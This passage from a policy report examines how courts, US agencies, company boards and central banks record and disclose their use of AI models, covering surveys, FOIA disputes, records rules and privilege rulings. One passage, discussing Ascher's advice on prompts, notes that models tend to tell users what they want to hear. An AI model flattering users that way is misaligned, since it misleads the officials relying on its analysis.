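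Fine and colleagues include a much better notice in their own paper. They disclose that they used ChatGPT-4 to find themes in participants' written comments and to help edit the paper, quote one of their prompts, and say that the first author checked the themes against the comments. A reader who distrusts ChatGPT can ignore the themes and still rely on the ratings. A judge could write a similar notice in two sentences, for instance saying that a model had summarised the expert reports and that the judge had then read the originals. Such notices would take some effort to write, so courts would probably have to limit them to important uses.

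### Choosing a threshold

A court could require disclosure of any AI use, only of material use, or only of drafting and deciding. The three thresholds catch very different things:

| Example | Any use | Material use | Drafting and deciding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge corrects the spelling in a finished ruling | Yes | No | No |
| A clerk finds a case with AI and then reads it | Yes | Usually not | No |
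| Staff give a panel an AI summary instead of the file | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chatbot settles a panel member's doubt | Yes | Yes | Only if the member treats it as deciding |
| A model drafts the reasons for a result the judge chose | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The survey of federal judges roughly shows how many judges each threshold would affect. A duty to disclose any use would cover the 62% who had used an AI tool in their work. It would produce a great many notices, most of them about uses no litigant could usefully contest. A duty limited to drafting and deciding would have covered only two to four of the 110 judges who described their tasks, and missed most of those who used AI for legal research.

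A judge can apply the narrow threshold without guessing what mattered. But it misses the summary in the nurse's case and probably the chatbot, which are the uses she would most want to contest. The line between drafting and deciding is also less clear than it looks, because people often discover a hole in their argument while writing it down. *What We Lose When Lawyers Let LLMs Write* (Mukherjee and Chakrabarty, 2026) raises a related question about what happens to "thinking like a lawyer" when models do the writing.

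A rule requiring disclosure of material use is closest to what the argument supports, but the person who used the model has to decide what was material. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* reports that the vast majority of judges in the survey said their use did not affect their rulings, so most would presumably disclose nothing under this rule. Some would not know what to disclose, since judges are not always sure what their staff use, and 45.5% said their court administration had provided no AI training, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026).

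Courts could make the test less subjective by listing tasks that always count as material. The list might include summarising evidence that the decision-maker does not read in full, supplying facts or arguments from outside the record, recommending an outcome and drafting reasons. Checking spelling, formatting text and finding cases that someone then reads would not count. Judges would still have to classify anything in between, and a few would get it wrong or lie. But a judge who had used a model to summarise unread evidence would find it harder to say no in good faith if asked about that task than if asked only whether AI had made a difference.

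## Records of AI use in regulators and government agencies

Regulators have to disclose more about how they reach decisions than judges, directors or rate-setters do. Before a US agency can adopt most new rules, it must publish a proposal, invite public comments and answer the important ones in writing. If someone sues, the agency has to defend the rule based on the record it compiled while making it. Courts rarely let challengers question officials about how they decided, so if the record doesn't show that a language model shaped the rule, the judges will probably never find out.

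### What a reviewing court sees

Suppose a rail safety agency wants to let railways inspect their brakes half as often. It publishes the proposed rule with a preamble, an introduction that gives its reasons. About 5,000 people and organisations send comments. Staff read them, and the agency issues a final rule with a second preamble that answers the significant comments. A union then asks a court to cancel the rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids "arbitrary" and "capricious" decisions.

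Judges reviewing a rule work from the administrative record, which includes the proposal, the comments, the studies and data the agency considered, and the final rule. They ask whether the agency examined the relevant evidence and gave a satisfactory explanation. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* points out that agencies must usually defend a rule on the reasoning and record they published. An agency whose preamble cites a nonexistent study can't simply substitute a real one once the lawsuit has started, whereas Judge Neals could withdraw his faulty CorMedix opinion in a day and write another.

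The union would probably not see any prompts. In 2017 the US Justice Department reaffirmed its position that deliberative materials are not part of the record. According to *Deliberating the Administrative Record and Deliberative Materials*, the department treats anything that reflects the agency's thinking before the decision as deliberative. That would seem to include a prompt, a model's first draft and a summary of the comments for the head of the agency. The union could ask the court to add a missing document, but the exceptions that allow this are narrow, and the union would first have to know that the document existed. The government has argued that it need not list the deliberative documents it leaves out.

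In *Alliance for Retired Americans v. Bessent* (2025), a dispute that did not involve AI, the record contained an email saying that the Treasury Secretary was "comfortable proceeding" in view of "the below analysis". The government had redacted parts of four earlier emails as deliberative, and the challengers asked the court to order their full release. If an AI model had written such an analysis, a challenger would learn that the official had relied on something without learning what it was.

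However, the comments themselves are in the record, which gives the public more protection than the nurse had in the licensing case. Suppose a railway engineer warned that brakes wear faster in cold weather, and a model's summary left out the warning. The union's lawyers could read the engineer's comment and see that the final preamble doesn't answer it. They would have a much harder time if the summary had mentioned the warning but made it sound trivial, because the preamble would then contain an answer, though perhaps a poor one.

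### The plan to draft rules with Gemini

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with its version of Google's Gemini. The story drew on agency records and interviews with six staff members. More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, and another recalled the presenter saying that most of what goes into preambles is "word salad". The presenter had Gemini produce a proposed rule on a topic from the audience. One employee remembered that the result looked like a real proposed rule but seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself.

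At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. He wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting.

The remark about word salad is more worrying than the 20 minutes. Judges examine the preamble more closely than any other part of a rule, and a model can write a plausible one for a decision that nobody thought through. The department also has fewer people to notice such a preamble, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

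The plan is well documented, but the evidence of what the department has done is thin. The 80% to 90% figure is one person's memory of a sales pitch, and nobody seems to have measured it. ProPublica's report that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule relies on one employee who had been briefed on the matter. Zerzan called the department "the point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that, and one called it marketing.

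The story did not identify the aviation rule, so readers of the department's new rules can't tell whether it is among them. The clearest later account, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, published in August 2026, reports that the department plans to use AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, to categorise public comments and detect their sentiment. That is a smaller role than drafting, though the department has not necessarily given up on AI drafting. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes mounting concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

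The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had an even more ambitious plan to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis note in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-written proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. At that rate, the rail agency's 5,000 comments would take 50 seconds.

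Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that rubber-stamps a model's choice has abandoned its duty to deliberate, even if the text reads well. They concede that this extreme case may never happen. DOGE's former general counsel has said that agencies still need human lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work. If the extreme case did happen, the union would still have to prove that the review took only 12 minutes, and the timings would probably be in an internal document outside the record.

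### Summaries of public comments

Several agencies use AI to process public comments, or plan to. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that judges whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plans to have AI sort and categorise comments, and says people will supervise throughout.

A count of supporters and opponents is of limited use, because an agency has to answer significant points but does not have to follow the majority. An engineer's warning about cold weather could matter more than 4,000 copies of the same form letter, but a tool that files it only under "opposes" leaves the warning out of its record.

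The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, has said that an agency's dependence on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach its duty to consider comments. Ascher and Lewis think the same could apply to summaries written by an AI model, though they admit that the rule's limits are far from clear.

Orbea and Froude argue in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI* that courts should look harder at AI use when Congress has left an agency a lot of discretion, when the AI does substantive work such as drafting the rule, and when the rule affects people's rights or safety. They count summarising documents in the record among the less worrying uses, because an expert at the agency can check the result and still makes the decision. That is reasonable if the expert also reads the documents, but an expert who reads only the summary, as the nurse's panel did, has nothing to check it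 against.

Checking a sample works badly for rare points. Suppose the model overlooks ten of the 5,000 comments, each making a serious objection. An official who reads 200 comments at random has about a one in three chance of finding any of the ten. She would have to read about 1,300 to have a 95% chance. Sampling is much better at finding frequent mistakes, such as confusing support with opposition.

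### Principles for checking the output

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026), an essay for the Harvard Journal on Legislation, gives the fullest practical advice. Ascher suggests that agencies supervise a model roughly as they would a junior employee. It can survey the literature, argue against a proposal or improve a draft, but staff must review everything it produces. Ascher says work that affects the substance of a rule should get more review, by more senior people.

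He would also have agencies generate only as much text as their staff have time to check. That limit alone rules out most of what DOGE proposed. Using a model to write a rule in 20 minutes saves very little time if a careful review takes six weeks, and an agency that saves time by skipping the review isn't doing its job.

Ascher thinks agencies should not use a model when checking its answer would take as much work as producing it. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule fits one court decision by reading the decision, but to check a claim that the rule fits every relevant precedent, she would have to search for the precedents herself. Ascher isn't sure whether summaries of public comments take less work to check than to write. He suggests testing a model on past rules for which staff have already analysed the comments, or comparing its summary with comments that staff independently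 consider significant. The first test seems more useful because staff who have read every comment can see what the model missed.

His advice on prompts is the most relevant to records. Models tend to tell people what they want to hear, so users should ask for counterarguments and avoid hinting at the answer they want. Anyone who reviews the output should also see the prompt, which is possible only if someone kept it. For example, a supervisor who receives four pages on why less frequent brake inspections are safe will read them differently if she knows the prompt was "explain why less frequent brake inspections are safe".

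Ascher also recommends asking the same question more than once, since answers can vary. Conflicting answers are a useful warning, though getting the same answer repeatedly from one model proves less than he implies.

Ascher presents his principles as provisional and does not claim that courts could enforce them. Others would go further. Skerry (2026), in a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, but offers recommendations because agencies are using it anyway. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues on the blog Notice & Comment that having a "human in the loop" falls well short of what agencies owe the public, because AI systems can't make policy decisions that depend on values. A ban would be simpler to state than Ascher's principles, but staff who ignored it would have a strong reason not to keep their prompts.

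### Which chats an agency has to keep

Courts and journalists can't obtain a prompt that nobody kept. The US National Archives addressed this in August 2026 in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. The Act requires agencies to document their decisions adequately, and agencies may destroy federal records only under an approved schedule.

Under the guidance, a chatbot prompt is likely to be a federal record if someone saves it in an agency system and either shares it with colleagues or uses it for official purposes. An output that an agency saves and uses is also likely to be a record, as is an AI-written summary that serves as the official account of a meeting. Using a chatbot does not in itself create a record. Unused research and chat histories that employees keep only as memory aids are probably not records. Text stored only on the servers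 of a service such as ChatGPT or Claude does not necessarily count as received by the agency.

These distinctions are sensible for trivial uses such as correcting spelling, but they work less well when a chat influences an important decision. Suppose the official in charge of the brake rule asks a chatbot on her phone whether the accident data justify the change, finds the answer convincing and approves the rule. The National Archives lists reliance in decision-making as one sign that something is a record, which suggests that the chat should be kept. But its examples of likely records involve material saved in an agency system, and she has saved nothing. Each agency decides for itself what counts as a record, and hers cannot make that decision about a chat it does not know exists.

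Agencies can quickly destroy some material that does count as a record. An agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. It may destroy a "transitory" record, one needed for less than 180 days and not for any legal obligation, when it no longer needs it. A model's rough summary that staff turned into an official one could well be intermediary. Rulemaking often takes more than a year, so the agency might destroy the summary before anyone could sue. The guidance does not cover the separate duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, which might require the agency to keep some of this material.

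The guidance could have asked agencies to keep any prompt and output that met a test of material use, wherever the chat took place. Staff would have had the extra work of copying conversations into the file by hand, but the official with the phone would have had the clear instruction she now lacks.

### The prompts that the housing department withheld

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request documents from a federal agency, which may refuse under nine exemptions. Exemption 5 covers deliberations before a decision. *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won't Say How* (Elliott, 2026) describes how the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) invoked Exemption 5 in response to a request about AI.

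Democracy Forward, a legal nonprofit, asked the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) how it used AI in its decisions. According to WIRED, HUD withheld more than 100 documents, nearly all under Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act. For a handful, the stated reasons included "draft of AI prompt" and "deliberative AI input". One withheld file was called "GPT defined Econ Analysis approach 11 10 25.docx". HUD also claimed the presidential communications privilege over a directory of prompts, although that privilege generally covers only the president and close advisers.

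John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, says that FOIA has no exemption for AI. He argues that computers "are not entitled to candor", which is what the privilege protects. Harper, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, adds that agencies can choose to release deliberative material even when the exemption covers it. She fears that HUD's reading could shield nearly every policy, since almost all of them may soon involve a chatbot.

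Mark Fagan, who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks agencies should generally say when they use AI to assess policy, but he has some sympathy for withholding prompts. He said that working through a problem often takes several prompts and that much of this work is deliberative. He also said he would not disclose a Google search for how other governments had handled a question.

The closest precedent is probably *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, from 2020. The EPA had refused to release part of a computer program called OMEGA, and a lower court allowed this under Exemption 5. An appeals court reversed because the requested part was not deliberative.

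This precedent helps requesters more with reusable templates than with prompts that express an official's own doubts. A template that staff run on hundreds of regulations works much like a program, because it contains instructions for an analysis and need not reveal what any official privately thinks. HUD's withheld directory of prompts may have contained several such templates. A prompt such as "I'm worried that this repeal is illegal, what am I missing?" is much closer to a frank note to a colleague. Courts may well protect it, since the official who typed it was arguably entitled to candour, even though the AI that received it was not.

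Templates are also the prompts most worth seeing, because one slanted instruction can affect every rule reviewed with them. FedScoop reported that a DOGE member pitched an AI tool called SweetREX to HUD, and that documents about the tool presented elimination as "the default case" for the regulations it flagged. Staff could presumably override the default, but they would have had to argue for keeping a rule, whereas previously someone had to argue for repealing it.

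The extent to which AI shaped HUD's policy must still be partly inferred. HUD employees told WIRED in 2025 that they had been asked for feedback on regulations an AI had flagged, which is fairly direct evidence. Democracy Forward also obtained a document in which "the system" had marked parts of regulations for removal, and infers from the terms of its request that AI was involved. That inference is plausible, but the document does not confirm it. Public Citizen considers it unclear whether anyone ever used SweetREX. The names of the withheld files show that somebody was writing prompts, but they don't connect a particular repeal to a particular output.

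Democracy Forward has sued over requests like these in *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), in which HUD is also a defendant. The government filed its answer in January 2026 and denied every allegation it did not specifically admit. A court may eventually order agencies to release prompts, but by then a repeal could have been in force for years.

The rules on keeping documents, showing them to a court and releasing them to the public are separate, and they treat the brake rule's paperwork quite differently:

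| Material | Must the agency keep it? | Would the court see it? | Could the public get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's comment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The final rule and its preamble | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A prompt template that staff share | Probably | Probably not | Disputed; HUD refused |
| An AI summary of the comments, circulated to staff | Probably, but perhaps not for long | Probably not | Disputed |
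| A chat on an official's phone | Unclear | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely, as the agency may have no copy |

### Asking the agency before it decides

WIRED reports that no US law requires the government to disclose its use of AI in making rules. No law does so explicitly, but Ascher argues in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that the Administrative Procedure Act may already require some disclosure. Courts have long made agencies reveal the critical facts behind a proposed rule. When an agency relies on a computer model, for instance to predict pollution, it must also explain the model's assumptions and methods.

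The comparison is convincing when a language model's output serves as evidence. If the rail agency writes that 70% of commenters supported the change, and a model counted the comments, readers need to know how it counted them. The comparison is less convincing when a model only made the preamble easier to read, and Ascher accepts that the duty might not apply to every use.

He also found an easy way to press agencies to disclose their AI use. His organisation, Governing for Impact, submitted a comment on a proposed rule about the federal civil service. It asked whether the agency had used AI and, if so, which product, with what prompts and outputs, how staff had checked the results, and whether outsiders had been involved. An agency probably has to give a reasoned answer to a comment that makes a legal argument for disclosure. Both the question and the answer go into the administrative record.

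The union could do the same with the brake rule. If the agency ignored the question, the judges would see that. If it answered, the union would have a specific claim to test, and a false answer would be much more serious than silence. But this works only if whoever writes the answer knows what the staff did, and a court may accept an evasive reply. The Department of Veterans Affairs recently implied in a final rule that it had used AI but declined to say how, according to Dooling and Ascher's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act*.

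Much of this legal analysis comes from groups that oppose the administration's deregulation, and Ascher wrote or co-wrote a good part of it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, on the other side of American politics, also asks whether an agency would be giving comments the consideration the law requires if AI drafted the responses and a staff member later reviewed them. Courts have not yet settled the question.

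### Public registers

Congress requires US agencies to publish inventories of their AI "use cases". The Treasury reported a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the repeal documents, as Ascher notes in his Harvard essay. The National Archives' *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* includes a trial of AI search in presidential email archives and another for handling FOIA requests. Juan-Carlos Rodriguez (2025) reported in *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* that lawyers say details of why, how and when agencies use AI have been hard to get. Journalists can use the inventories to work out what to ask for.

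But the inventories list systems and projects rather than individual uses. Several agencies have given their employees a general-purpose chatbot, and a single entry for it could cover both an employee correcting punctuation and another asking which safety rules to repeal. An official's use of a chatbot through a private account won't appear at all. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools, has the same gap.

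The engineer could learn from an inventory that the agency owns a tool for sorting comments, but not whether staff used it on the brake rule or read the comments themselves. Agencies could fix this fairly easily by adding a page to each rule's public file that names the tool, the task and the person who checked the result. For the brake rule, the page might record that a model grouped the 5,000 comments by subject and that two named employees then read all of them except the form letters. The engineer would know that a person had seen his warning, and the union would know whom to ask if the agency never answered it in the preamble.

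## AI use by company directors: minutes, confidentiality and legal discovery

Company directors explain less about how they reach decisions than regulators or judges do. Board minutes usually record which papers the directors received, that they discussed them and that they approved a proposal. The minutes seldom show how anyone prepared, and shareholders may not see them unless they sue.

Suppose a board must decide whether to buy a competitor for $400 million. On Friday the directors receive 300 pages of papers for a meeting on Tuesday. One director uploads them to her own ChatGPT account and reads only the two-page summary it produces. The summary leaves out that one customer accounts for half the competitor's sales and can leave next year. She votes for the purchase, and the minutes say that the directors considered the papers. If the customer leaves and the shareholders sue, their lawyers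 will find nothing in the minutes to suggest that she used ChatGPT.

### How many directors use AI

The most useful figures on directors' own AI use come from *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026), a survey that collected 777 usable responses from board members in January and February 2026. About 73% of those who answered the question used AI in their board work, including 16% who were only experimenting. Of the users, 40% used it to read or summarise board papers, 32% to draft minutes and about 20% to assess risks. Only 14% of respondents had clear guidelines, and 53% said AI had never been on their board's agenda.

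The true share of Norwegian directors who use AI is probably lower than the survey found. About 1% of the estimated 70,000 people invited gave a usable response, and 57% of those respondents used AI daily. The researchers call their results an upper bound. Two of the three are not affiliated with a software company, but the Norwegian School of Economics ran the survey jointly with Orgbrain, which sells board software with an AI tool for writing minutes.

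Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed staff who support boards, mostly company secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance specialists. Of those at public companies, 71% did not know whether their directors had used AI for meeting-related work in the previous six months. At companies worth between $2 billion and $10 billion, 85% did not know. A company secretary typically sends out the board papers and writes the minutes, so is the person outside the board most likely to know about directors' AI use.

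Two companies that sell board software report much higher use. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) puts it at 92% of directors, and ends by advertising OnBoard's own AI product. Diligent's *Boardroom AI use is rising faster than board oversight* (Schindlinger, 2026) reports 82%, up from 66% the previous September. *Using AI in the Boardroom* (DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz) cites a figure of 35% from a survey by the accounting firm PwC, but PwC asked a different question.

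| Reported by | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | Norwegian board members | Do you use AI in board work, even experimentally? | 73% did |
| OnBoard | Directors among 531 governance professionals | Have you used AI for board work in the past six months? | 92% had |
| Schindlinger | 104 directors of US public companies | Have you used generative AI for board work in the past six months? | 82% had |
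| DeNicola and colleagues | 556 directors, in 2025 | Has your board brought AI into its oversight role? | 35% said it had |
| Deloitte | Governance staff at 73 public companies | Has your board used AI for meetings in the past six months? | 71% did not know |

A director who once asked ChatGPT to explain an accounting term could truthfully answer yes to OnBoard's survey question and no to PwC's. Timing also matters, because use seems to have grown quickly after PwC's survey. The software companies benefit if boards worry about uncontrolled AI use, so other evidence is preferable where it exists, though their figures may still be accurate.

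The surveys agree better about the use of AI to summarise board papers. About 30% of Diligent's respondents had done this, and the Norwegian result works out at roughly 29% of all respondents. OnBoard's figure is about half. If the rate is 30% and directors' habits are independent, a board of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one director who does this. If the true rate is only 10%, because AI enthusiasts are more likely to answer such surveys, the chance is still 65%.

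### Where the papers go

Most of the Norwegian users (82%) used consumer tools such as ChatGPT. Of the respondents who answered a question about data, 18% said they actively shared financial information with AI tools and 17% said they actively shared strategic information. By a broader count, which seems to include occasional sharing, 46% of directors who paid for their own subscriptions had shared strategic information, compared with 42% of those with company accounts and 18% of those with free accounts.

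Personal subscriptions are the main concern because directors who use them share about as much as those on company accounts, but probably no one at the company has checked the provider's terms. In Diligent's survey, 49% of respondents had heard of board members using consumer tools for board work, though several may have heard about the same person.

Few companies can tell whether their directors use unapproved AI tools. Deloitte reports that 6% of public companies monitored or audited company devices and accounts to manage this risk, while a third had taken no specific measures.

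### Whether a chatbot can be an adviser

Courts are generally reluctant to punish directors for a business decision that turned out badly if they acted in good faith and informed themselves first. In a lawsuit over the $400 million purchase, the director's preparation could therefore matter more than whether the price was right.

Delaware, whose law governs many large US companies, lets directors rely in good faith on the company's officers and on outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. A director who relied on ChatGPT might argue that it was such an expert.

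That argument looks weak. The company did not choose ChatGPT for this task, and nobody checked whether it could summarise acquisition papers reliably. ChatGPT also has no professional duties. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the federal judge Jed Rakoff gave a similar reason for refusing to treat a chatbot as a lawyer, saying that legal privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who can face discipline. His ruling was about keeping documents confidential, so a court considering a director's reliance on advice would not have to follow it.

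The director would have a better argument if the company's finance staff had tested an approved tool and checked its summary against the papers. She would then be relying on the finance staff, as directors have always been able to do, and wouldn't need to show that an AI model can be an adviser. Even so, DeNicola and colleagues warn directors that a summary is no substitute for reviewing the papers.

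Directors also have good reason to use AI. A board gets nearly all its information from the managers it is supposed to supervise, who may leave out something inconvenient. A director could have a model compare management's forecast for a competitor with the competitor's own public filings, then ask management about any discrepancy. A complete ban on AI would deprive the board of that check. But if she doesn't disclose that her figures came from a model, management can't easily tell whether she has found a real problem or the model has made one up.

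### Minutes drafted by a model

Minutes may be the only official account of what a board did, so it is hard to accept OnBoard's description of tidying them up as "the lowest-stakes use" of AI. Suppose two directors asked about a large customer's contract and management promised to look into it. If a model shortens this to "the board discussed customer contracts", it removes the best evidence that anyone asked the right question. A model could also make a rushed discussion sound thorough.

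AI note-taking can also create a much fuller record than the minutes. Orgbrain's tool works from a recording of the meeting and produces a transcript, draft minutes and an analysis. Unless the company deletes the recording and transcript, a shareholder's lawyer may be able to ask for them and compare them with the approved minutes. The comparison would help shareholders hold the board to account, but directors might speak less freely. Kevin Warsh had the same fear about rate-setters at the Bank of England.

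In the Norwegian survey, 60% of respondents were comfortable with AI as a note-taker and only 13% with AI as a decision-maker. The gap is sensible, but someone who attended the meeting should still check the AI's draft minutes before the board approves them. The board should also set a retention period for recordings before any dispute arises.

### Deleted chats

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A director may delete her AI chats to keep them out of discovery, but the provider may still have them. Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, explains that OpenAI normally removes a deleted ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days. A court stopped it from doing so for more than four months in 2025.

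The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. In January 2025 a magistrate judge refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of ChatGPT's output, but by May she had changed her mind. Her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

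Lightcap writes that the order covered free, Plus, Pro and Team ChatGPT accounts, but not Enterprise accounts. So chats that a director deleted from a personal account would still have been preserved, while a company with Enterprise accounts could delete its directors' chats under its own rules.

OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI agreed to keep the logs it had already preserved, except for requests from the European Economic Area (which includes Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A chat that an American director deleted in June 2025 could therefore still be in storage, though OpenAI says only a small legal and security team can access it.

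The publishers have also won access to some chat logs. In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The law firm Jones Walker says he considered users' privacy interests sincere but adequately protected, partly because OpenAI would first remove identifying information. He also noted that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

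This lawsuit poses little risk to directors, since the publishers are looking for copied articles and have no obvious interest in acquisition plans. But it showed that users can't count on deletion, because a court may order the provider to keep a chat for reasons unrelated to the user. Shareholders suing over the $400 million purchase would more likely demand the chats from the director herself.

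### Chats and legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets people keep confidential discussions with their lawyers out of a lawsuit. The work product doctrine separately protects material prepared for litigation. In February 2026, two US federal courts considered whether either protection applies to conversations with a chatbot.

Bradley Heppner was an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned that he was the target of an investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. Federal agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. Judge Rakoff ruled that the prosecutors could read them because Claude is not a lawyer, its privacy policy allowed Anthropic to pass users' data to third parties, including government authorities, and Heppner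 had acted without his lawyers' direction. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff left open whether he would have ruled differently if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

A week earlier, a federal court in Michigan had protected AI material in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff had no lawyer, and the court held that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one did not count as showing the material to an opponent (summarised in Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*). Kirkland & Ellis' *Two Federal Courts Chart Diverging Paths on the Discoverability of LLM Interactions* (2026) treats the two decisions as opposites that leave the question unresolved, while Perkins Coie, also a law firm, sees both as applications of existing law. The facts explain some of the difference, since a litigant without a lawyer has to prepare the case personally,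 whereas Heppner had lawyers and acted without them. But the judges also disagreed about whether typing something into a chatbot counts as sharing it with someone.

The disagreement hardly matters for a director preparing for an ordinary meeting. If she has a chatbot summarise acquisition papers, she would probably have no protection under either ruling, because she is neither asking a lawyer for advice nor preparing for a lawsuit.

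The greater danger is to material that was privileged before a director uploaded it, such as the legal advice that board papers often include. Judge Rakoff wrote in a footnote that Heppner gave up privilege over any privileged information he typed into Claude. A company could reasonably argue that the privilege belongs to it and that a single director cannot give it away. In Norway, 41% of directors who paid for their own AI subscriptions had shared legal information with the tools.

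### The chief executive who asked ChatGPT

No documented case appears to have depended on a director's undisclosed use of AI. The closest is *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), a Delaware judge's ruling about a chief executive who was apparently also a director.

Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio that makes *Subnautica* for $500 million in 2021 and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. The studio's three leaders kept operational control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for specified reasons. By May 2025 a sequel was nearly ready for its first release, and Krafton's main forecast was for an extra payment of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared looking like a "pushover".

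A colleague warned Kim that dismissing the leaders would probably not cancel the extra payment and could bring a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also answered that the payment would be "difficult to cancel". He kept asking, and ChatGPT suggested a task force and later drafted a strategy that included taking control of the studio's publishing rights. Krafton followed most of its recommendations and dismissed all three leaders in July. In March 2026 the judge found that Krafton had broken the contract, reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period for earning the payment.

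Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the payment. Deleting them did little to help him, because the court had the message he sent one colleague on Slack (a workplace messaging service) describing ChatGPT's answer, and the strategy he had sent to another.

Krafton lost because it had no valid reason under the contract to dismiss the leaders. Kim's ChatGPT conversations were vivid evidence of what the company wanted, but it would probably have lost without that evidence, despite the title of Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger's *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* draws the narrower lesson that executives' prompts may become evidence if they were not written to seek legal advice from a lawyer. The colleagues Kim worked with knew he was using ChatGPT.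 If he had told nobody and then deleted everything, the judge might never have learned that ChatGPT was involved.

### Whether to keep a log

A log of her prompts could help the director in the $400 million case if it showed that she asked the model for the deal's weakest points and then looked them up in the papers, but it might hurt her if it showed that she asked for three reasons to vote yes. DeNicola and colleagues worry more that honest questions will be used against directors. A director who types "could this purchase ruin us?" is doing her job, but an opposing lawyer could quote the prompt as proof that she knew the danger. They advise boards to manage how they create and keep such records, so that litigants cannot quote them selectively.

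This argument is reasonable, but it considers the record only from the directors' side. Shareholders have few other ways to find out how a director prepared, so their ability to demand the AI chat log would also make it useful for accountability. If an excerpt is misleading, a director can usually correct it by producing the rest of the conversation, but not after deleting it.

DeNicola and colleagues' other advice would reduce undisclosed use within the board. They suggest putting AI on the agenda, having directors regularly tell each other how they use it, and allowing only company-approved tools. They also suggest that lawyers consider how far management should review directors' prompts. That could backfire, because a director who suspects the chief executive of hiding losses is unlikely to ask about them in a system that the chief executive's staff can read. It would be safer to have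 the prompts reviewed by someone who reports to the board's chair.

OnBoard recommends a written policy that directors sign, and reports that 88% of respondents with an enforced policy said their board had become more effective over the past year, compared with 55% of those with no policy. Only 32 respondents had an enforced policy, and the company acknowledges that their boards were more likely to be large or well resourced. Its suggestion of an anonymous survey of directors is more convincing, since it costs little and lets directors admit to using AI without being identified. Half of the public companies in Deloitte's survey had no policy on directors' AI use, and only 21% had any guidance on legal, disclosure or record-keeping questions.

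None of this advice settles what the minutes should record. For routine work, a line naming the tool and the task would probably be enough. Before a vote on something as large as the $400 million purchase, the board could circulate any AI summary that a director was relying on and file it with the other papers. A colleague who had read all 300 pages might then notice that the largest customer was missing from the summary.

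## AI use around central bank rate decisions

A rate-setting committee can leave a much fuller record than a company's board, and some central banks keep transcripts of the meetings. But a transcript covers only what people said at the meeting, after most of the preparation was done.

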